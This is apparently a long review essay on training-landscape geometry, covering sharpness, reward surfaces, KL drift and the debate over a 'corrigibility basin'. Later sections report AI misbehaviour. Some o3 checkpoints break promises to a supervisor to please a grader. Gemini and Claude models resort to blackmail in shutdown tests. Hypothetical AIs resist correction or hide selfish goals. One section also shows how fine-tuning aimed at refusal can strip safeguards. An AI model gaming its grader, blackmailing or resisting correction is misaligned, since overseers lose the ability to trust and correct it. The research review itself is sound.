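Most of this evidence comes from networks that see the same images many times. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of language models with 43 to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated further training on it at various learning rates. At many checkpoints, the simulation stayed bounded at the learning rate in use but diverged at a slightly higher one, which is the sign of the edge of stability. Training left the edge when the learning rate dropped far enough, and small batches kept it away from the edge for most of the run.

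They also found that the models were never quite at a minimum. Some directions always curved downwards, though after the early phase the strongest downward curvature was less than a tenth of the strongest upward curvature. Cai and colleagues had to cancel this downward curvature before running the simulations, because otherwise the approximation diverged at every learning rate, even though the real loss did not. So for these models, the question of whether flat minima are better is about the flatness of points that are not minima.

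In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues tracked sharpness while training models with 93 and 170 million weights. It jumped after the first update and then fell steeply, whereas Cohen and colleagues describe a slow rise. This helps explain why engineers raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, since a high rate is unstable while the surface is still sharp. When Zhou and colleagues cut this warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled.

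Later in training, after 20,480 steps, models trained with larger batches were in narrower basins and had a lower loss on new text. This reverses the pattern that Keskar and colleagues found in image classifiers. But the models had not trained on equal amounts of text. The largest batches held 7.8 million tokens and the smallest 0.49 million, so the model with the largest batches had trained on 16 times as much. For the same amount of text, small batches lowered the loss faster.

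Zhou and colleagues explain the narrower basins with a formula for noisy training. In the long run, the probability of finding the weights in a given basin is proportional to

exp(−L/τ) / √(det H),

where L is the loss at the bottom, det H is the product of the curvatures there, and τ is the strength of the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The volume of a bowl is also proportional to 1/√(det H). So between basins of equal depth, this kind of training does choose by volume, as Huang and colleagues supposed. When the noise is weak, even a small difference in depth outweighs a large difference in volume. The formula assumes extremely small steps, noise of a special form and enough time to move between basins, and real training may satisfy none of these.

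Raising the batch size 16-fold, cutting the learning rate 16-fold, or changing each by a factor of four all reduce τ equally, and the three loss curves were nearly identical, as predicted. Cutting only the learning rate, by a factor of four, gave a different curve. Zhou and colleagues then started with small batches and enlarged them late in training. The model ended with nearly the same loss as one trained on large batches throughout, after training on about a quarter as much text. The wide basin was useful as an intermediate stage, and the model improved when larger batches reduced the noise that had kept it there.

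## Does a policy stay near where it started? Reward surfaces and drift

In nearly all the training described so far, the examples stay the same whatever the network does. Reinforcement learning is different. The network, or policy, chooses actions, such as a robot's movements or the words of an answer, and receives a reward for the result. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The reward surface gives the expected reward for every setting of the weights:

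J(θ) = E[R(τ)],

where τ is one complete attempt at the task by the policy with weights θ, and R(τ) is the total reward for that attempt. Training tries to climb this surface.

A reward surface would look like a loss surface turned upside down, except that the policy has to produce its own data. A classifier is trained on every labeled photograph even if it has learned nothing so far, but a policy that never takes the right action learns nothing about it.

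Suppose a policy has one weight, w, and takes the right action with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The reward is 1 for the right action and 0 for any other, so J = p, and the slope of the surface is p(1 − p). With very small steps, the policy takes about 13 units of time to climb from p = 10% to 50%, but about 1,013 units to get there from 0.1%. The surface rises all the way, with no saddles or local optima, but it is almost level where success is rare. In practice, training also has to estimate the slope from the policy's own attempts. At p = 0.1%, a batch of 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of containing no successes, in which case the estimated slope is zero.

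*Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* is one of many papers that call the objective non-stationary because each update changes the data the policy encounters next.

The 2025 paper adds that some methods use the network's own predictions of future reward as training targets, so errors can compound. But if the tasks and rewards stay the same, so does the surface J(θ), and only the part of it that the policy samples changes. The surface changes when developers change the tasks or retrain a learned reward model during training.

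### Climbing with poor estimates

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured the accuracy of the gradient estimates used to train simulated robots with PPO and TRPO, two standard methods that usually base each step on about 2,000 of the robot's actions. They compared these estimates with a nearly exact gradient computed from ten million actions. On a humanoid robot, the usual estimates pointed in a very different direction from this gradient, and they became less accurate as training went on. The cosine between the two was sometimes zero or negative, yet the robots kept improving.

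Part of the explanation may be that errors cancel over many steps while progress adds up. If each step has length 1 and a cosine of 0.05 with the true gradient, 400 steps move the weights 20 units in the right direction and about 20 units sideways. After 10,000 steps, the weights have moved 500 units in the right direction and about 100 sideways. This assumes that the errors are independent and that the true gradient keeps its direction, though it does so only roughly and for a while. Ilyas and colleagues regard the question as open.

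They also plotted the reward surface along two directions, that of a training step and a random one. With few attempts per point, the surface looked jagged, and good points were impossible to tell from bad ones. With many attempts per point, it looked fairly smooth. The jaggedness came from the sampling, so a jagged plot of rewards is not by itself evidence of a jagged surface.

PPO and TRPO don't climb the reward surface directly. They collect attempts with the current policy π₀ and then climb a substitute,

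E[(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)) · A],

where π(a|s) is the new policy's probability of action a in situation s, and A estimates how much better that action was than the policy's average. Early in training, the substitute and the true reward rose in roughly the same directions. Later, steps that raised the substitute often lowered the reward. Far more data largely solved this problem for TRPO, but not for PPO.

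### Where the reward surface is flat

Language models often learn from a reward model, a second network trained on people's judgements to score answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a more accurate reward model is not necessarily a better teacher. If the scores hardly vary across the answers a policy tends to give, the reward surface is flat around that policy, even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly.

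For example, suppose a policy gives three answers equally often. An accurate reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, from best to worst. A less accurate one scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, ranking the last two in the wrong order. If each answer has its own adjustable weight, the slope for the best answer is its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. That slope is 0.0033 with the accurate model and 0.21 with the less accurate one, so the best answer's probability at first rises about 63 times as fast with the less accurate model.

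Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 100 would fix this example. It would not help a policy that almost never gives a better answer, because there is little variation in its scores to amplify. That variation depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works well for one language model can leave another on a plateau. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion weights supported the theory.

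A policy on a plateau can seem settled shortly before it changes. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that learned to reach a piece of cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Then it reliably headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible. It went straight to the cheese only in the last phase. The gap between its reward and the best possible reward fell in steps, much like the loss of a network that moves from saddle to saddle.

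### Cliffs in the direction of training

Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, plotted reward surfaces for 27 common test environments, including simple balancing tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. They began with slices along random directions, using the filter normalisation of Li and colleagues. The surfaces had broad, smooth peaks for easy tasks and large flat areas or noisy spikes for games with rare rewards. When they trained 18 agents from different random seeds on each of four environments, the plots for each environment looked very similar.

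Sullivan and colleagues then replaced one random direction with the gradient. The reward often changed much faster along the gradient. In almost every environment, they sometimes found a cliff, where the reward held steady or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. Some of this contrast could come from the scale of the plots, since any peak looks like a cliff if the axis is long enough, so they tested whether the cliffs affect training.

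Sullivan and colleagues chose 12 saved policies that faced a cliff and 12 that did not, and trained each a little further with PPO and with an older method, A2C. In one setting, A2C lost 7.0% of its reward at the cliffs and gained 4.4% elsewhere, while PPO lost 0.2% at the cliffs and 0.1% elsewhere. They take this as evidence that PPO avoids cliffs. But PPO's reward changed by at most 0.4% in any of the eight settings, with or without a cliff, so it may have avoided large losses mainly because it hardly changed the policies.

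PPO is designed to change a policy cautiously. Once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, π(a|s)/π₀(a|s), leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further out does not increase the surrogate objective. This limits how much the policy's behaviour changes rather than how far its weights move, and the two can be very different.

### A small step in 7 billion directions

Suppose fine-tuning changes each of a model's 7 billion weights by 0.0001. The whole step has a length of 0.0001 × √(7 × 10⁹), or about 8.4. To see what it does to one output, let g be the gradient of that output and δ the list of changes. For a small enough step, the output shifts by about

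g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_N δ_N.

If g has length 1 and all its entries are the same size, each entry is about 0.000012, and changing each weight shifts the output up or down by about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. If the signs of the weight changes are random, nearly all these shifts cancel, and the total is typically about 0.0001. If every sign matches the gradient, the shifts add up to about 8.4, roughly 84,000 times as much.

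Suppose the output is the log-odds that the model refuses a harmful request, and the model refuses 99.9% of the time at the start. The random change barely affects that rate. If each weight instead moves by the same amount as in the random change, but always in the direction that makes refusal less likely, the rate falls to about 19%, provided the linear approximation holds that far.

The contrast between a well-aimed change and a random one is largest when the gradient's entries are all equal. If the output depended on a single weight, both changes would shift it by 0.0001. Real training doesn't line up perfectly with the gradient of any one behaviour, but even a cosine of 0.01 gives a shift of 0.084, more than 800 times the random one. The low intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning also shows that a well-aimed change can have a large effect.

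Random changes do not always have such small effects, though. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that the region around a pretrained model is dense with versions that are better at particular tasks. Its method, RandOpt, finds them by making random changes and testing the results, then combines the predictions of several versions. In the example above, the best of 1,000 random changes would shift the output by only about 0.0003. For random guessing to work, the changes must be larger, the gradients longer, or the surface more curved than the example assumes. The calculation reliably gives the ratio between the effects of aligned and random changes of a given size, but not the size of a random change's effect in a real model.

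### What a safety basin shows

Plots of "safety basins" seem to offer reassurance about fine-tuning. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), by Peng and colleagues, introduced them by measuring how safely a language model behaves when its weights change. *AsFT* (2025) writes the plotted surface as

f(α, β) = S(θ + αd₁ + βd₂),

where S is usually the share of harmful requests that get past the model's safeguards, and d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The basin is the set of points, within chosen limits on α and β, where S stays below a threshold. The definition specifies that d₁ and d₂ are random.

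Peng and colleagues still found the basin when they changed how they measured safety. They replaced a search for refusal phrases with an 8-billion-parameter classifier, and they tried a second set of requests based on 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. But these checks don't show what happens in directions that a random draw would miss, and fine-tuning does not move the weights in a random direction.

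Later work by Chen and colleagues lets us compare the two cases. They found that Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 when they added random noise of typical size 0.003 to every weight, which moves the model about 250 units. They also derived a lower bound on safety after fine-tuning that depends only on how far the weights have moved, whatever the direction.

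A standard theorem about Gaussian noise shows how far such a bound can reach. If a score between 0 and 1 averages p under noise of size σ around the weights θ₀, then around any other weights θ it averages at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖θ − θ₀‖/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The bound comes from the overlap between the two clouds of noise. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, it falls to 0.61 at a distance of 0.003 and to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.0038. The fine-tuning step in the example above was 8.4 units long, over 2,000 times further.

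The same measurement shows a basin that extends 250 units in random directions but guarantees very little beyond 0.004 units in the worst direction. The noise is 250 units long because it adds up over 7 billion weights, but its typical size along any single direction, σ, is only 0.003. Chen and colleagues' bound gets stronger in proportion to σ. Fine-tuning usually does less damage than a move in the worst direction would. The guarantee also applies to the fine-tuned model only if the noise is still added.

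### Distance in behaviour

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far apart two policies are by their behaviour. For one prompt, the divergence of a new policy π from the original π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / π₀(a)],

with the sum over all possible answers a. It is zero if the two policies give every answer equally often. Moving the two-weight network from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) changes its weights by about 9 units and its function not at all, so any policy built on its output would have a KL of zero. In the refusal example, the random and the aligned changes to the weights have the same length, but their KLs are practically zero and about 5.1.

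The source of the training answers partly determines how far reinforcement learning moves a policy from the original, as measured by KL divergence. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) examines why online reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from its own current attempts, makes models forget less. A small calculation suggests one reason. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 20% of the time, by method B 0.1% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. If training only removes the wrong answers and keeps A and B in proportion, the KL is ln(1/0.201), or about 1.6, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. If the model instead learns to copy a teacher who always uses method B, it is also always right, but the KL is ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9.

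Developers often add a penalty to keep the policy near its starting point, so that training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy for this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A large enough reward can therefore still move the policy far from its starting point. For example, if an answer has an original probability of 0.1% and a reward of 1, while every other answer has a reward of 0, then with β = 0.1 the best policy gives that answer a probability of 96%.

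A policy can also change a lot on a few prompts while the KL stays small, because KL is usually averaged over prompts. If a model's refusal rate falls from 99.9% to 19% on one prompt in a million and nothing else changes, the average KL is about 0.000005. Rewording harmless answers throughout would produce a much larger average. KL is a better guide than distance in weights to how much a policy has changed overall, but the change that matters for safety may be on a few prompts and barely affect the average.

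### Drift that the reward does not measure

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for a change of this kind in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. One policy can earn reward by doing what its developers intend, and another by working out what the grader will approve. As long as the grader approves of the intended behaviour, the two policies act alike and have the same height on the reward surface.

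Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model aims to satisfy its grader, or only to finish the task or be honest, by fine-tuning copies of it on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and were given a coding task that gave them an incentive to use it. The copies should behave much the same if the model aims only to finish the task or be honest, but differently if it aims to satisfy the grader.

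They applied this to saved copies from an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

By late in the run, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues ran a broader test at four points in the run, using preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The rise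 was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the evidence was mixed on the other two.

The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please one authority, and it mostly passed. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

This is good evidence of drift in one training run, but the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two results are compatible if the drift depends on the amount or kind of training, which differs between the models.

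### How traits spread

The reward surface poorly explains changes to a policy that leave the reward the same. Several recent papers instead use ideas from population genetics. They treat a model's possible answers as a population in which answers with higher reward become more common, and so do the other traits those answers have.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average into two parts:

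Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w·Δz]/w̄.

Here z is the amount of the trait in an answer, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. The first term is selection, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The second term covers changes in the trait within each kind of answer.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones sound confident. If training keeps only the correct answers, the share of confident ones rises from 50% to 60%, even though the reward doesn't depend on tone. Once every answer is correct, training has no wrong answers left to discard, so the share stops rising.

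The hitchhiking paper (2026) tested the equation on features inside a language model as it learned to solve school mathematics problems. One experiment kept the answers' trait scores fixed for 20 training steps to isolate selection. A feature's initial correlation with the reward indicated whether the feature would become more or less common, but not by how much or by what path. The features levelled off while the model's accuracy was still improving.

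*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same approach at a larger scale. Its predictions combine how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning with its selective advantage, meaning how much the reward favours it. The starting point alone was informative, but some behaviours became far more or less common during training. The report also gives a rule for the reward itself,

dR/dt = κη·σ_R,

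where σ_R is the spread of rewards among a group of answers to the same prompt and κη is a constant of the training recipe. After fitting the constant on one run, the developers compared the predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 runs and found a correlation of 0.79. Like the theorem of Razin and colleagues, the rule makes progress depend on how much the rewards vary.

Steady selection can look like stability followed by a sudden change. In the simplest model, a trait's log-odds rise by a constant amount at each step, say 0.01. If 0.1% of answers have the trait at the start, 2% have it after 300 steps, 50% after about 690 and 96% after 1,000. A developer who checked at step 300 might conclude that the policy had stayed where it started. The calculation includes nothing that pulls the trait back, so it doesn't show whether a well-aligned model would correct such a drift itself.

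Selection could also explain why a policy might come to seek reward as such, because working out what the grader will reward helps in almost every environment, while a trick specific to one environment helps only there. *Physics of RL* explores this in a toy model and finds that the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over. Within the range studied, enough variety always makes up for a low starting rate.

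Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a general framework for measuring the pressures that make traits spread, and it too predicts that varied training favours strategies that work across environments. If the prediction is right, adding more kinds of tasks, which is a common way to discourage tricks that work on only a few, could encourage reward-seeking.

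Such changes can come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, as well as from reinforcement learning. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that supervised fine-tuning causes many of the safety-relevant properties of Google's Gemini. One version trained only in this way sometimes resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test and was confused about the date. Both traits came largely from the model that had written the example answers. Having a different model write the answers to some small sets of prompts removed the traits, but leaving those prompts out did not.

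## Is there a basin of attraction around alignment?

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people responsible for it want. Nobody knows how to specify that exactly, so it matters how close a first attempt has to come. Some researchers hope that an imperfect attempt would correct itself. In their hill-and-valley picture, a good outcome lies at the bottom of a wide basin, and a system that starts anywhere in the basin will end up at the bottom.

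The proposed basin usually surrounds corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept and assist correction. A corrigible AI lets people switch it off, tells them about its mistakes and doesn't manipulate them.

### Close enough to help

Christiano (2017) argues in *Corrigibility* that most agents would want a successor that shares their own preferences, so any error in those preferences would persist, and later versions might add more. A corrigible agent instead wants a successor that shares the preferences of its overseer, the person it works for. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it can still tell that the overseer would want this rough understanding improved, so it helps to improve it. Designers therefore only have to get close enough for this process to begin.

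Christiano contrasts two images of alignment. If it is a balance beam, a series of AIs, each designing the next, could fall off at any step. If it is a ravine, they walk along the bottom and stay on course unless they jump somewhere else entirely.

The argument depends on why the AI accepts correction. If it does so only because it shares the overseer's long-term values and expects correction to serve them, then slightly wrong values give it a reason to resist the person who wants to fix them. Christiano's agent instead acts on what the overseer wants now, which includes having a working off switch. Predicting that people want one takes little knowledge of human values.

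Christiano calls the ravine picture a simplification because some small changes to a mind would still make it stop being corrigible. Designers therefore have to build AIs whose likely successors stay in the region where the picture fits. An AI that learns corrigibility from examples may also fail to apply it in unfamiliar situations.

*0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. An AI has a reason to protect most goals from change, but not this one, so an almost corrigible AI should help its developers make it fully corrigible. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) presents this "corrigibility attractor" as a hypothesis.

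### A process with no loss to lower

A loss basin is a region of parameter space where the training loss is low, with higher loss around it. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which some process ends in the same state. The process in Christiano's argument need not lower any loss. It is a cycle in which people and an AI look for faults in the AI and build the next version.

A small model shows what determines the size of such a basin. Let e be a system's distance from full corrigibility. Suppose each redesign removes a share ½ − e of the existing fault and adds a new error n:

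e_next = e − (½ − e)e + n.

The share shrinks as e grows because a less corrigible AI helps less, and beyond ½ the AI makes its fault worse. If redesign adds no errors (n = 0), every system that starts below ½ approaches zero. If n is 0.04, systems that start below 0.4 settle at 0.1, and those that start above 0.4 get steadily worse. If n is more than 0.0625, there is no basin, and the fault grows from any starting point. The basin depends on how much the AI helps and how many errors redesign adds, neither of which can be read from a plot of the training loss.

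Theorems about loss surfaces therefore don't settle the question either way. Furman and colleagues proved that certain networks have no bad valleys, but that result is about whether small steps can lower an error, not whether an AI would help remove its own flaws. A critic of the corrigibility basin also can't appeal to the rarity of minima on random surfaces, as one participant did in the debate described next. That result is about a surface's critical points, and redesign may not follow the slope of any surface.

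### A million conditions

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that a corrigibility basin seems improbable in a space with many dimensions. If a corrigible algorithm has a million parameters, something has to pull it back when it drifts away from corrigibility along any of the million dimensions. If each dimension met this condition with a probability of 99.999%, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 22,000.

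Byrnes also gave an example of such drift. A change along one dimension might distort the AI's idea of what it means for a person to want something. Changes along two others might damage its grasp of how people communicate and its ability to monitor itself. The AI might recover from any one of these changes but not from all three together.

Faults that feed each other can make this happen. Suppose each redesign halves two faults, x and y, but each fault also causes new errors of the other kind:

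x_next = 0.5x + 0.8y and y_next = 0.8x + 0.5y.

If both faults start at 1, both are 1.3 after one redesign and keep growing. So even if a million checks each showed that one fault shrinks by itself, they would not prove that the system is stable.

One reader replied with a mock proof that there are no valleys on Earth. The slope at the lowest point of a valley must be zero in every direction, so infinitely many conditions must hold. The proof fails because these conditions are not independent. On smooth ground, if the slope is zero towards the north and the east, it is zero in every direction. The reader concluded that we have to ask what forms a valley, and likewise what would keep an AI corrigible. A participant answered that a randomly chosen latitude and longitude will rarely be the bottom of a valley. Corrigibility is also a point that people pick in advance, so it isn't enough for the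 process to have a stable point somewhere.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, pointed out that Byrnes's reasoning would rule out an AI keeping any property, including riskiness. By that reasoning, an AI could stay risky only if something pulled it back along a million dimensions whenever it drifted towards safety. Shah added that one could dispute that 1 + 1 = 2 in the same way, because it requires that 1 + 1 is not 3, not 4, and so on forever.

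Byrnes agreed that one proof can settle all those sums at once, and described the million conditions as a way to shift the burden of proof. There may be a good reason why an AI would stay corrigible, but that reason has to cover every condition. A reader who writes as Vaniver explained that a long list of conditions should worry us when no single fact settles them all. For example, the claim that nobody else uses the name "Vaniver" becomes less plausible as the number of people grows.

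The disagreement is therefore about what mechanism would reduce an AI's faults, and the number of dimensions matters much less. If a single mechanism halves every fault at each redesign, correcting faults in a million dimensions is no harder than correcting them in one. Christiano and Shah see that mechanism as the AI's own wish to remain correctable, together with enough intelligence to act on it.

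*Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, tries to build such a mechanism into the goal itself. An AI that expects a reward of 10 if it blocks an update to its goals, and 4 if it allows the update, has a reason to block it. The paper's method instead scores each action by the reward the AI would expect if it could block updates without losing any reward. The AI then scores 10 either way, so it gains nothing by interfering. It also has to pursue this score myopically, without planning for later scores. The paper proves that such goals discourage deliberate self-modification, and it reports corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models given the goal in their prompt. This single rule covers all the ways of blocking an update, but developers still have to train a model that actually has the goal.

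### Training secures what it measures

Byrnes accepted that a system can be stable in a high-dimensional space. Gradient descent reliably lowers a loss that depends on millions or billions of weights. If someone could measure corrigibility perfectly and trained an AI to score well on that measure, Byrnes would accept that the AI would become corrigible and stay so, whatever the number of dimensions.

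No existing loss function measures whether an AI is corrigible. A corrigible AI and a deceptive one can take the same actions and so have the same loss, just as a model can earn the same reward whether it aims to complete its task or to satisfy its grader. When the losses are equal, training does not favor the corrigible AI. Byrnes suggested that an adequate loss would have to use interpretability tools to infer the model's motives.

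Without such a loss, the AI has to keep itself corrigible. It must understand what corrigibility is, want it, and know itself well enough to preserve it, even though learning may change any of these. In Byrnes's example, an AI wants to do whatever its supervisor wants. It learns that she cares deeply about her best friend, and because it tends to adopt her attitudes, it comes to care about the friend too. Then it considers what it would do if the supervisor tried to hurt the friend, and decides it would disobey in that one case. The AI has stopped being corrigible, although each step grew out of its wish to serve her.

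Shah replied that this is a general problem of keeping goals stable, and that a more intelligent agent should be better at it. A toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain will press some of them, but an adult who knows what they do will not. Byrnes answered that the order matters, because an AI may become capable of great harm before it can keep its goals from drifting. The geometry of parameter space does not determine which ability comes first.

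### A stable point may have a narrow basin

Vaniver noticed that the debate had mixed two claims. One is that a fully corrigible AI would notice and correct small departures from corrigibility, which would make corrigibility a stable point. The other is that even a roughly corrigible AI would become fully corrigible, which would make the basin broad. The first can be true without the second, just as a marble in a small dent on top of a hill is stable but will roll down the hillside if pushed moderately hard.

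Shah expected an agent with a 95% correct definition of corrigibility to help its designers reach 100%. Byrnes's counterexample was an AI that does what its supervisor wants, except that it refuses to cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The exception will hardly ever matter, so the AI seems more than 99.9% corrigible. But if the supervisor tries to remove the exception, the AI has a reason to resist.

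Another reader described an AI that follows instructions only when people ask politely. That fault would show up far more often than the one about frogs, but it is easy to fix, because someone can politely ask the AI to follow all instructions. The frog fault is rarer but more dangerous, because the AI will resist attempts to fix it. So the percentage of correct behaviour is a poor measure of distance in this basin. The small model above misses this difficulty because it reduces every fault to a single number, e.

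### Faults that tests cannot show

Gillen (2025) argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that the picture hides how engineers find faults in the first place. His example is a new kind of cargo ship that its builders can test only on a lake. Leaks, drag and poor balance show up there, and the builders fix them. But the customer needs a ship that can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests can't show whether rusted bolts will hold in such a storm, so the builders have to work out from theory how waves and salt will strain each part, and then test the parts for that strain.

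For an AI, the storm is the situation after it has helped with many large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. It may turn out to have a desire that nobody noticed because the desire had never been achievable. It may also examine a habit that kept its behaviour acceptable, and drop it. Gillen expects that many problems will remain after developers have fixed all the ones they can see. The easiest fix, training against examples of the bad behaviour, may remove the behaviour, and with it the evidence of its cause, without removing the cause.

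Gillen thinks the AI's help doesn't solve this because the AI, like its developers, can only guess how it will change. One reader asked why the AI couldn't report a problem as it began to feel it, while it still wanted to help. Gillen agreed that it could if the change was gradual, but thought most such changes would be quick. Other readers compared these changes to losing religious faith, which often happens in stages. Gillen accepted the comparison, in which the developers correspond to a pastor who tries to notice the doubts and redirect them.

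Gillen concludes that this route to advanced AI is nearly certain to fail, and reports some success in persuading Harms of the problem. The ship example makes a good case that passing tests is not enough, but the near certainty is harder to support because it rests on a list of many hidden faults that could survive testing. One reader pointed out that many events might reveal bad motives without there being many independent ways to have them. A single motive, sound or bad, could determine whether many of those events are dangerous. The replies found the same weakness in Byrnes's million conditions.

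### Whose values lie at the bottom?

Roger Dearnaley is more optimistic, arguing in *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* that almost any rough approximation to alignment should correct itself, provided the AI understands that people built it and may have made mistakes. A sensible designer would not build a powerful servant with goals of its own, so an AI that finds such goals in itself can recognise them as a design flaw. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, a follow-up, examines what an AI needs for this reasoning to work.

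Readers objected that an AI can know what its makers want without wanting it too. A partly selfish AI might hide its selfishness instead of removing it. Dearnaley thought a slightly selfish AI would accept the argument for fixing the flaw, but agreed that a saddle point lies somewhere between serving its makers and serving itself, and that an AI past that point could become more selfish. The saddle point is part of the basin's edge, and nobody has measured how far a real system is from it.

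Dearnaley also disputed Gillen's argument in the comments, saying that a more capable AI can do more of the correcting itself. They disagreed most about an AI that accepts correction because it is uncertain what people want. Suppose such an AI thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is good, and believes that people are three times as likely to object to a bad plan as to a good one. One objection lowers its estimate to 33%, and the AI drops the plan. If it starts at 99%, one objection lowers its estimate only to 97%, and it goes ahead.

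Gillen argued that an AI that stops deferring once it has learned enough was never properly corrigible, since corrigibility is supposed to protect against mistakes by the AI's designers. Dearnaley replied that strong enough evidence can always reopen a question, and in this example five independent objections would bring the 99% down to 29%. But this works only if the AI interprets objections correctly. If a design error led it to believe that people object to good and bad plans equally often, no number of objections would change its conclusion.

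Even a perfectly corrigible AI might lead to a bad outcome if its overseer has poor judgement. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, treats the overseer and the AI as one agent whose values may be distorted. The overseer might put too much weight on a current ideology, or prefer advisers who never disagree. For the pair to end up with good values, there must also be a broad basin around human values. But if that basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could benefit from it too, so corrigibility has less of an advantage. One reader guessed that the basin is thin in some dimensions and thick in others, so that a careful civilisation would stay inside it. Dai doubted that ours is careful enough, given how few people work on the problem.

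### Evidence from trained models

To test for a basin directly, researchers could give a model a known fault, let it help design its successor, and measure whether the fault shrinks over several rounds. Summarizing an interview with Harms recorded in October 2025, Wilbin wrote that essentially no empirical work had tested Harms's proposal. Later experiments are relevant to parts of the argument.

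*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut the model down. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests after further training.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
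| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals that also explain the model's values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More refusals of this kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests lowered the scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Gillen warns of this kind of repair, which hides a fault without removing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The model trained on the advice to users, which looked much less like the tests, did best on the broader audit. So some alignment training improves behaviour beyond the cases it covers, and developers can check this by keeping some tests separate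 from training.

The way Kutasov and colleagues made the advice examples also supports Christiano's argument a little. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the examples, then rewrote its answers to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of the tests, thus helped to produce a version that misbehaved in about 1%. But people, not the model, found the fault, designed the procedure and supplied the standard.

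Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. The result shows that the two kinds of training work well together, but it doesn't show that a model would return to good behaviour after training pushed it the other way. The researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

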